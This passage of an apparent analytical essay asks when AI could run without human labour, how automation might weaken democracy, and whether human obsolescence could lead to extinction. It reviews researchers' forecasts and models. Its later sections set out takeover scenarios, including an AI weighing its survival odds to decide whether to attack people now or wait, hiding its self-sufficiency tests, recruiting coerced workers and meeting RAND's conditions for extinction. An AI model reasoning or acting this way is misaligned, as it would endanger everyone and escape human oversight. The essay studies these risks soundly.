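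The result is very different if robots can do the repairs. If each robot works 120 hours a week, fewer than 2 percent of them could keep the rest running, even if every robot broke down weekly. Lee himself says that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them. Frequent breakdowns therefore make robots expensive, but they make people necessary only while there are some repairs that robots can't do.

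Lee also suspects that human bodies have advantages engineers don't know how to copy. A cut finger heals, and a person can work for decades. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. This is partly why he allows that self-sufficient AI may never arrive.

### The last 1 percent

For most tasks, Lee expects a specialised machine and a human helper to be cheaper than a humanoid robot. A robot bolted to the factory floor might do 90 percent of a job, while a person would bring it the next box of parts. As the machines improved, they might do 95 or 99 percent, but companies would then expand production and hire people for the remaining work.

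Suppose AI now depends on 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess. If machines took over 99 percent of the work at every stage, 300,000 people could produce the same output. If output then grew a hundredfold, the industry would need 30 million people again. The number of workers needed would fall only if automation outpaced growth, which is also the condition for wages to fall in Korinek and Suh's model.

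Spreading the work across distant sites increases the number of people needed. Suppose 100,000 mines, substations and factories each need half an hour of human work a day. That is 50,000 hours, or 6,250 people on eight-hour shifts. But if each site needs somebody on hand when a problem arises, it takes at least 100,000 people, and about 420,000 to cover every hour of the week. Travelling repair teams could reduce the number where a delay did little harm. Because the work is so spread out, Lee doubts that thousands of people could be enough before automation was complete. He isn't sure whether the right figure is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

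Cotra's figure for today is also a guess, and it depends on whom she would include. A technician at TSMC also needs farmers, doctors and bus drivers, and counting them would push the total far above tens of millions. The total would be much lower if she counted only people who work directly on the chips, power plants and mines. That narrower count makes sense at first after a sudden disaster, since technicians could live on stored food for a while, but over several years the wider count would be closer to the truth.

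### Working with an earpiece

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. One is the point at which a small number of unskilled people, directed by AI through cameras and earpieces, could sustain a population of AI systems. This matters to Cotra because AI would no longer need people with particular skills.

Better equipment could make it more practical for an AI to direct human workers. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a glove called Tactus that records a hand's position and what it touches. He imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves so that it can correct their work as they do it and collect data for its own use. Brooks thinks robot makers lack this kind of touch data. The people wearing the gloves might therefore help train the machines that replace them, as experts do in the "Codifier's Curse".

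The number of people an AI system needs matters because it affects how hard they would be to recruit or control. A system that needed ten million workers would depend on the cooperation of whole countries. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough to support an AI takeover.

Workers' power depends on their skill as much as their number. A thousand technicians whose knowledge nobody else has could bargain hard or refuse to work, much as Samsung's workers did on a larger scale. They would have little such power if they only followed instructions, because the AI could replace any of them with almost anyone else. The remaining workers could therefore gain or lose power as the headcount falls.

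### Twenty-one technologies

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, University of Tokyo researcher Yamakawa (2024) tries to list everything AI would need to survive in the physical world without help. Yamakawa drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT.

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Hardware (7) | Self-repair; self-diagnosis; manufacturing and replacement; spare parts and materials handling; robustness and security; physical protection; self-replication |
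| Resources (3) | Sustainable energy; energy efficiency; finding and processing materials |
| Sensing (2) | Recognition of objects and events; advanced sensors |
| Learning (4) | Evolutionary computing; self-supervised learning; reinforcement learning; transfer learning |
| Cooperation (5) | Communication technology; communication between AI agents; judgement by human ethics; judgement by the ethics of an AI society; the ability to develop ethical rules |

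Yamakawa then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (months to several years) to 5 (possibly over a century). They gave separate ratings for AI with full human support, with remote support, and with none, on Earth or in space. In four of the five runs, the technologies were rated harder to achieve with less human help. With full support, many were rated achievable within several decades. Without any help on Earth, two of these runs put many of them a century or more away, while the other two gave several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics.

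In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order it had given in the fourth and rated AI alone in space as the easiest case. A method that can give opposite answers to the same question is poor evidence for any date, and Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much. The models were also from 2023 or early 2024, before most of the recent progress in robot control.

The list is more useful than the ratings. The four learning technologies need no mines or factories of their own, and Yamakawa expects research on them to speed up as AI contributes. Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the hardware group. The ethical items are less clearly necessary. An AI civilisation might repair its power plants without sharing human ethics, though its members would need some way to cooperate.

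AI could also become less dependent on people one technology at a time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes such a path for machine industry in space, where factories wouldn't need air or a comfortable temperature. They would rely on Earth for complex parts during most of the construction, but would need fewer over time. The paper estimates that the project would take several decades to a century, so it is unlikely to be fast enough for Cotra's forecast.

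### Machines more like bacteria

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Very capable systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop small machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria. These machines could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so they would not need quartz mines or TSMC.

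Bacteria show that something tiny can copy itself from common materials, but no known organism can run anything like a modern AI system. Early research on tiny self-copying machines would also depend on the laboratories, power stations and human workers that the machines are meant to replace. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He and Cotra disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could invent such technology. Robot statistics from 2026 have little bearing on that question, and Cotra says it is hard to show that this route is very unlikely.

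### Numbers to watch

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to measure for the route through robots. Cotra would plot the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoids produced each year. She would also ask why good hands don't exist. If a company could make one for $100 million, the problem would be cost, which tends to fall with experience, but if nobody could make one at any price, the wait might be much longer. She would also watch tests of how well robots cope with small changes in their surroundings, and would lengthen her forecast if scores stopped improving.

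Lee would look at the number of humanoids, their abilities, and above all their cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if companies redesigned equipment to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign he was wrong.

So far the evidence is mixed. Humanoid shipments and control test scores have risen quickly, as Cotra would expect. But few of the robots go to factories and warehouses, and their makers publish almost nothing about repairs, the measure Lee cares about most.

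If specialised machines spread quickly while humanoids remained rare, Lee would conclude that people were still essential for the last part of each job. But Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain as progress, though she accepts that the final step might require humanoids or something more exotic.

She most wants a detailed map of that chain, showing the number of people, machines and power plants at each stage and how many of those people could die without affecting the AI. Researchers could then update the count each year. One of the few figures they could already include is SEMI's estimate that more than 97 percent of component logistics is unsuited to robots. The count would be much harder for mines, ports and power lines, because the work is spread across so many companies and countries.

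## People as customers, owners, taxpayers and soldiers

If machines could run every factory, mine and power plant, firms and governments might still need people to buy goods, own businesses, pay taxes or fight. But most people buy, save and pay tax out of their wages, so the end of paid work could also weaken their role as customers, owners and taxpayers.

### Who would buy what the machines make

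A common objection to full automation is that an economy without wages would have no customers. Senator Sanders's office's *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* applies this objection to AI companies, which could sell little to people with no income. The traditional reply is Say's law, the early nineteenth-century idea that producing goods creates the income needed to buy them. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, asks whether lost demand could instead destroy supply. If machines make $100 of goods, somebody receives $100, but that person may already have everything they want.

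In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day and no more, while the workers spend all their wages on the same two foods. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers switch to picking coconuts, and cheaper fish may leave the workers better off. When machines also pick the coconuts, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners still want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

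A simple formula shows how far output could fall:

Output = fixed spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Fixed spending is the amount people spend regardless of their income. In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents.

| Labour share | Average spending from an extra dollar | Fixed spending | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
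| 60% | 62 cents | 38 | 100 |
| 5% | 23.5 cents | 40 | 52 |
| 5% | 23.5 cents | 76 | 99 |

If the labour share collapses and cheaper goods raise fixed spending only from 38 to 40, as Imas assumes, output nearly halves. If lower prices doubled fixed spending, output would barely change. The result therefore depends on whether people run out of things they want to buy. Imas doubts they will, because earlier generations never imagined buying air conditioning or video games, and wealthy owners might spend heavily on living longer.

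The formula also leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, investment has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump, which he thinks is unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Full automation might supply them. Binder's automated economy could reinvest half its output and double every 20 months, so owners who didn't want to consume more could spend their money on more robots. Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because governments would act first. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that AI could cause a slump by moving income away from workers, but that a central bank could produce a boom instead by loosening monetary policy.

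Firms could not easily solve the problem themselves, as Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers, and one firm replaces a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $30,000. The worker used to spend the same amount at all ten firms, so each loses $5,000 in sales. The firm that dismissed the worker still gains $15,000. But if all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 and loses $50,000 in sales. (The example assumes that whoever sells the AI buys nothing from these firms.)

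More competition makes the trap worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss in demand that its own automation causes. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, wouldn't stop the race to automate, and that only a tax on automation would. Their model covers a single sector, so it explains how firms that sell to households could ruin one another, but not why a company that sells robots to mines would have to close.

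Production can also serve buyers other than ordinary households. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that states would want control of territory, rich individuals might want to colonise Mars, and companies would trade land, energy and computing power among themselves. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, shows that an economy of machines alone is possible in theory. Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as investments, but Korinek's model treats both the same way.

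The very rich might not even need a market. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to sell cars to pay for food, clothes and cleaning. With capable robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow food, sew and clean for the family, and sell nothing. A lack of customers would be disastrous for a supermarket, but people who controlled machines and had other uses for them could keep producing.

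### Living on what you own

People who own shares or land can keep buying things after their wages stop. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this was probably wrong about the past but will hold in a future where machines can replace workers.

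In the past, as owners accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and made workers' time more valuable, which tended to limit the owners' share of income. Robots that need no workers would remove that limit, so Trammell and Patel expect the owners' share to approach 100 percent.

Most people own too little to benefit much. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent held no shares in 2022. Among the poorer half, housing makes up about half of all wealth, and houses contribute nothing to making robots. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach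 about 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families each own $100,000 and earn 20 percent a year on it. One reinvests all its earnings and the other spends half. After 20 years, the first has about $3.8 million and the second about $670,000. Today the poorer family's children could make up some of the difference by working, but they couldn't if work paid almost nothing.

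Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have been able to catch up by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, but this would no longer work under full automation. Minerals and oil could replace only a little of the lost income, because natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

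Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. It could, for example, if machines became perfect substitutes for people, which Albrecht treats as an extreme case where human work would be worthless. But in Restrepo's model, machines can replace workers perfectly and wages still hold up. Labour's share vanishes only because computing power keeps growing.

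Much therefore depends on whether capital can accumulate without limit. Albrecht points out that investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, plus perhaps 3 to 5 percent for waiting. An investor who wants 5 percent will buy a robot that earns 30 percent of its price a year and loses 20 percent of its value, but not if rapid progress makes it obsolete so quickly that it loses 30 percent. Accumulation could then stop with capital's share at 60 or 70 percent, and people would still earn a large part of national income.

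Binder's estimates suggest that returns could fall a long way before investors stopped investing. With $30,000 robots, the automated economy could expand by almost 60 percent a year after replacing worn-out equipment, more than ten times the rate Albrecht's savers require. But the calculation uses ordinary rates of depreciation, and machines could become obsolete much faster during an AI boom. Land and energy would also eventually become scarce. Albrecht's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that labour's share must reach zero than against the claim that it could fall very far.

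The argument about owners assumes that property rights survive. Courts and police have protected small shareholders partly because governments needed the cooperation of people like them.

### Why rulers might stop sharing power

The argument that automation endangers democracy has six steps:

1. Rulers need money and armed force to stay in power.
2. Modern states have obtained both from the mass of the population.
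3. People can withhold them by striking, refusing to pay taxes, disobeying orders or rebelling.
4. Rulers have therefore granted votes, schools, welfare and legal rights in return for cooperation.
5. AI and robots could provide the money and the force instead.
6. Rulers who no longer need cooperation will stop paying for it.

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies that earn their income from AI will lose their financial incentive to invest in people, much as some governments with oil have. They call this the "intelligence curse". Even if parents still want human teachers, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because AI would not run out and would also replace the people who run the government and the army.

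The main source of tax revenue can shift from workers to owners even if tax rates stay the same. Suppose a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits, and workers receive 60 percent of national income. It collects 24 percent of national income, three quarters of it from workers. If the labour share falls to 10 percent, the government collects only 16.5 percent, and less than a fifth of that comes from workers. It would then have far more reason to please the owners of machines. Carvalho expects governments in that position to strike deals with AI companies, which would gain a say in what the state pays for.

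Some of the richest people might pay no tax, because a family whose robots grow its food and clean its house has no sales, payroll or shopping to tax.

Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on force. A government that mistreats the communities its soldiers and police come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that limit, and AI surveillance could help the state stop protests before they grew. Carvalho cites research in China which found that local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these helped suppress it. Officers still had to act on the footage, so this is evidence that AI strengthens police forces but does not yet show that it replaces them.

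Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of their wealth and power mainly because they feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. If factories had no workers, strikes could no longer stop them. Carvalho presents the collapse of democracy as a worst case that governments could prevent, whereas Drago and Laine describe the loss of incentives as the default outcome.

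Binder also points to competition between states. If robots could make weapons and operate them, a country with few people could defeat a much more populous one. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Governments would therefore be under pressure to automate even if they preferred to keep their soldiers. Binder compares them to rulers who live on oil revenue and can ignore their people, and warns that automation could make "every state a petrostate".

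The least certain step is the prediction that rulers will stop paying for cooperation they no longer need. If output grew a hundredfold, keeping everyone at today's average standard of living would take less than 1 percent of it, and a ruler might pay that out of kindness, habit or a wish to be admired. But the cost could be higher if people needed land and energy that rivals were using to build weapons. A ruler who paid out of kindness could also change his mind, and people could not make him continue.

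### Mass armies

Some historical evidence links military need to political power. *The Intelligence Curse* describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient metals. Bronze made good weapons but was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could carry them, and this elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

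In more recent times, the effects of armies and industry are hard to separate. In a chapter on AI and democracy, Boix writes that industrialisation helped create mass politics by changing where people lived and worked and by raising their living standards, while successive weapons shifted the balance of power between states and citizens. If people's power came from factory work and military service, automation would threaten it. But democracy might survive the loss of both if higher living standards mattered more and people stayed well off.

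The military explanation fits only some of the dates when countries extended the vote. Britain gave the vote to all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them for the First World War. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and Russia introduced general conscription in 1874, three decades before it held elections for a national parliament. Military service may have strengthened people's claim to the vote, but it was neither always necessary nor enough by itself.

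Education may also have helped countries become democratic. Kulveit and colleagues note that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and that both countries became democracies about two generations later. If rulers need no skilled workers, countries might no longer become democratic this way. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues more broadly that democracy is unusual in history and grew out of conditions that might not last.

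### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the closest existing comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing most of their citizens. According to *Rentierism and Democracy*, a university blog post, the political scientist Michael Ross argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that such governments use low taxes and favours to avoid accountability. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, though those that were already fairly democratic did not.

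Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on natural resources did not promote dictatorship. Comparing countries at a single date can mislead, because an oil-rich autocracy may have been an autocracy before anyone found the oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the effect may exist only in certain regions or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource wealth helped them industrialise, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

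The resource curse is less uniform than some writers on AI suggest. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among resource-rich states where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. That description is hard to reconcile with Oman's steep fall in child deaths.

The source of a government's revenue also doesn't determine how it treats people. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and that the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is one of the world's richest countries, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press for decades before it found oil. Its experience, like Masi and Ricciuti's result, suggests that institutions built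 before a new source of wealth appears can control it.

But Norway's government still needs its people. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but not whether democracy would last if the government had no practical use for its citizens.

Qatar is closer to that situation, since foreigners do most of the work and gas provides most of the government's revenue. Its citizens live well but have little say in how they are governed. In 2021 they elected two-thirds of the members of an advisory council, and in 2024 the country abolished those elections after a referendum. Qatar shows that people can lose or lack political power without becoming poor. But it is a monarchy with only a few hundred thousand citizens, many of whom have family or tribal ties to those in power, and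 a government might be less generous to hundreds of millions of strangers.

Every oil state has depended on human soldiers, officials and engineers. If oil sometimes weakens democracy even when rulers need these people, full automation could have a larger effect, because rulers would need people even less. The mixed evidence on oil is therefore a reason to doubt that the loss of democracy is inevitable, but not a reason to think the danger is small.

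### Securing a share in advance

Citizens of democracies can still vote, and could use that power before their labour loses its value. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people, since AI may have no use for leisure. Trammell and Patel likewise think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings.

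One option is a public fund that owns shares and pays everyone an income, as Alaska's does on a small scale. Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per person. If it paid out 3 percent a year, each Norwegian would get about $9,000. If automation raised the return to 20 percent, the fund could pay out half of that, about $30,000 each, and still grow by 10 percent a year. Imas prefers such funds to taxes on AI companies because they don't discourage investment. But Norway and Alaska built their funds with oil money. A government without such a windfall would have to tax or borrow to buy the shares, and would pay much more for them if it waited until investors expected full automation.

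Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, but acknowledge it would be hard to enforce. Suppose one of two countries raises its tax and investors put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital. At a return of 100 percent, it takes less than a year. Factories that need no workers could also move to almost any country. Governments would therefore have to cooperate, but a country that refused might soon outgrow the rest.

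Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers if governments introduced it while labour still mattered, because people would have fewer machines to work with and would earn less. But if voters wait, they might lose the power to pass it. *Position* argues for acting early, before governments lose their incentive to care. Workers might be in a strong position shortly before full automation, when Binder expects a building boom to raise demand for electricians and factory staff.

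Institutions can also outlast the needs that created them. Retired people do little paid work and would be of little use in a war, yet they vote and receive pensions. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the whole improvement to Social Security, the public pension system. He thinks the welfare state is unaffordable in its present form but politically impossible to dismantle. Pensioners are good evidence that a group can keep its benefits after it stops producing. But they live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the government still needs those workers. If nobody's work mattered, pensioners could no longer rely on those workers' bargaining power either.

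Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but believe that incentives outweigh them in the long run. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, they propose changing the incentives by helping ordinary people own and control AI systems, so that these people could still earn money and compete with large companies. This would preserve some of ordinary people's power only if a person's own AI were worth hiring when large companies had far more computing power.

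People could also have power through the damage they can do. Trammell and Patel note that someone who isn't needed for production may still be able to destroy a great deal, and they hope societies could find a safe way to give everyone enough of this power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym after physical work has disappeared. The main difficulty, which the comparison leaves out, is that the power to disrupt an automated economy might also let a few people cause a catastrophe, and a government with good surveillance would try to take it away.

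How long voters have to act depends on how fast technology advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while robots still needed technicians and armies still needed soldiers, people would keep some of their leverage until it resumed.

### Unneeded by rulers or unneeded by AI

Carvalho describes the central conflict as "Humans vs Humans", in which a few people control the machines and no longer need the rest. Kulveit and colleagues consider how those few might lose control too. Companies that let AI make investment and hiring decisions could outcompete companies that wait for human approval. Politicians might rely on AI to write laws and explain them, until elections had little effect on what the government did. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves. All of this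 could happen without an AI plotting against anyone, and it could leave billionaires and presidents with as little influence as unemployed workers.

A ruler could stop needing most people long before AI does. A dictator who bought an army of drones might be able to ignore his own citizens while the drones still depended on chips from Taiwan. Taiwanese technicians would then have more power over him than the people he governed. Once AI could maintain and replace its own hardware, it would need neither the technicians nor the dictator.

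Human rulers also need food and air, they may have children, and many want an audience. A self-sufficient AI would need none of this to keep running, so whether it looked after people would depend on its goals, or on whether people could still control it.

The safeguards differ too. Elections, courts and taxes can restrain the people who own AI, but they would do little against a system that officials could no longer switch off. Making AI obedient reduces the risk that it escapes human control, but a commander with an army of perfectly obedient machines would no longer be restrained by soldiers who might refuse orders. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could preserve some of that restraint if the commander couldn't retrain it.

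## Whether being unneeded could lead to extinction

If AI could maintain its own hardware, and if its owners could stay in power without voters or soldiers, people would lose the protection that comes from being useful. They would die as a result only if someone or something also had both the means and a reason to kill them, or had a reason to let them die.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What it needs beyond the outcome above it |
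|---|---|
| People have no jobs but have an income | Machines do the work for less, and rent, shares, pensions or public payments replace wages |
| People are alive but have no power | Rulers or AI systems can ignore votes, strikes and protests, and people can't regain their influence |
| Poverty or conflict kills a large part of humanity | People lose food, shelter or safety, and nobody who could help them does |
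| Extinction | The cause of death reaches every group of survivors, and none of them can adapt or rebuild |

A disaster such as a war could kill millions of people who still had jobs and votes. But anyone who argues that people will die because machines have replaced them has to explain each step from replacement to death.

The gap between mass death and extinction is especially wide. A disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and in very different conditions, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to show why rescue, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail. They treat humanity's permanent loss of power as a separate catastrophe, which could happen while people stayed alive and even prosperous. People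 who hand decisions to machines but can still take them back haven't lost power in this sense.

Public estimates of the danger often mix extinction with other outcomes. A "p(doom)" is someone's guess at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Elon Musk has said about 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, says 10 to 20 percent but calls any such figure a wild guess. Someone who thought that AI had a 20 percent chance of taking permanent control and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone could truthfully give either number as their p(doom).

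### What dependence prevents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They expect AI with strange goals that "sees little use in keeping humans around", in the words of a Lawfare review. But having little use for something is not in itself a reason to destroy it. A city has little use for its pigeons, but most people leave them alone unless the birds get in the way or someone decides they spread disease.

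Usefulness can protect people even from an AI that cares nothing for them. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that wants zinc, which people mine. No government can punish the AI, and the miners can't escape. The AI can seize everything at once, after which people have little reason to mine more, or it can take a share every year, like a tax. It will choose the tax if:

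δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets in the first year by seizing everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The AI values next year's zinc at δ times this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1. If S is 100 tonnes, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax people rather than seize everything as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient because it could exist indefinitely. He therefore warns that training AI to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers favour, could make it more likely to seize everything.

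The protection disappears if robots can do the mining. Suppose the AI could seize the mines and produce 60 tonnes a year without people. That is more than the 40 it would collect in tax, so it would gain more by seizing the mines than by taxing them, however patient it was. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than mining, so people would keep a comparative advantage in zinc. As with the farmer's horses, this advantage helps people only if what they produce is worth more than the land and energy they use.

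Even in this case, the AI gains by taking over the mines rather than by killing the miners, whom it could tell to leave. Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, responds to the common remark that AI won't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work. A million of them eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and Grace guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the payment to them. AI can communicate with people, so even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take fewer of the AI's resources than a fight.

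Grace accepts that the comparison with ants eventually fails, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI may one day do everything people can. Her argument is a good reason to expect some trade while AI still can't do some of the things people can. It is a weaker reason to expect people to survive for centuries afterwards, because their offer to move away would have value only while they had somewhere to go.

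AI's dependence on human labour also does little to stop people losing power. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that AI might take control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work.

### An AI that still needs its victims

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI that killed everyone at once in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too, because its chips last perhaps five to seven years and the people who knew how to replace them would be dead.

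A clever AI might work out how to run power stations and chip factories by itself, but until it had tried, it would be risking its future on untested skills. AI Impacts argues that people could easily notice such tests, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a bad intention. One reader objected that the argument overstates the AI's difficulties because AI Impacts never seriously tried to solve them from the AI's position.

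An AI might not need to hide the tests. If Cotra is right that companies will automate their supply chains as fast as they can, they will have AI practise these same skills. An AI with hostile goals could then wait. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine AI rulers who keep the survivors of a war comfortable and entertained while robots build an economy that doesn't need them. In their scenario, dependence on people delays the killing only until that economy is finished, when the AI turns all living things, including people, into fuel and building material.

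Waiting is also risky for an AI, since people might discover its plans or replace it with a newer system. Suppose an AI gives itself a 60 percent chance of surviving without people today. In ten years it would have enough robots to raise that to 95 percent, but there is a 50 percent chance that people would shut it down first. Waiting would therefore give it a 47.5 percent chance of survival, so it would do better to attack people now. If the chance of a shutdown were only 10 percent, waiting would give it an 85.5 percent chance, and people would be safe for the time being. An AI that expects people to replace it soon therefore has less reason to hold back.

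An AI could also kill people because it overestimated its own abilities, and then die itself. Or it might not value its survival. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but accepts that some human murderers also kill themselves. The argument is strongest against a sudden massacre by a careful AI in the next few years, and it no longer applies once AI can maintain itself.

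### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by examining how AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death of every human as extinction.

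They concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Even if AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world, some people would probably survive. Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors, because people could move to the poles if necessary. The team did consider engineered diseases a plausible threat, along with the deliberate release of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide.

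Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, a disaster would therefore have to kill all but about one person in two million. The survivors would include communities that had deliberately cut themselves off from everyone else.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

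1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help while it hid what it was doing.
4. It would have to keep working without human support, because it would still have to find the last survivors after society had collapsed.

The fourth condition is close to Cotra's idea of self-sufficiency. She expects AI to reach it within about ten years, and Lee expects it within about fifty. Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of the four conditions would fail, but he finds it plausible that someone could build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He favours more safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people would lose too many benefits.

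The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce such risks, objected that a far more intelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that people already know. It also argued that RAND had used the wrong test, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

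This is a serious gap in RAND's analysis. An AI that had already won wouldn't need to hide, and isolated communities couldn't stay out of its reach for ever. But the objection only shows that extinction would be easier after a takeover, and the AI would still need a reason to cause it. The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how much a conqueror's goals matter. Most Dutch people survived, but the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

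### Death as a side effect

The first of Vermeer's conditions, that AI must aim at extinction, may not be necessary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, who wrote before he co-founded OpenAI that a powerful AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, even if "it simply doesn't care about us much either way". He added that most goals could make use of resources that people need.

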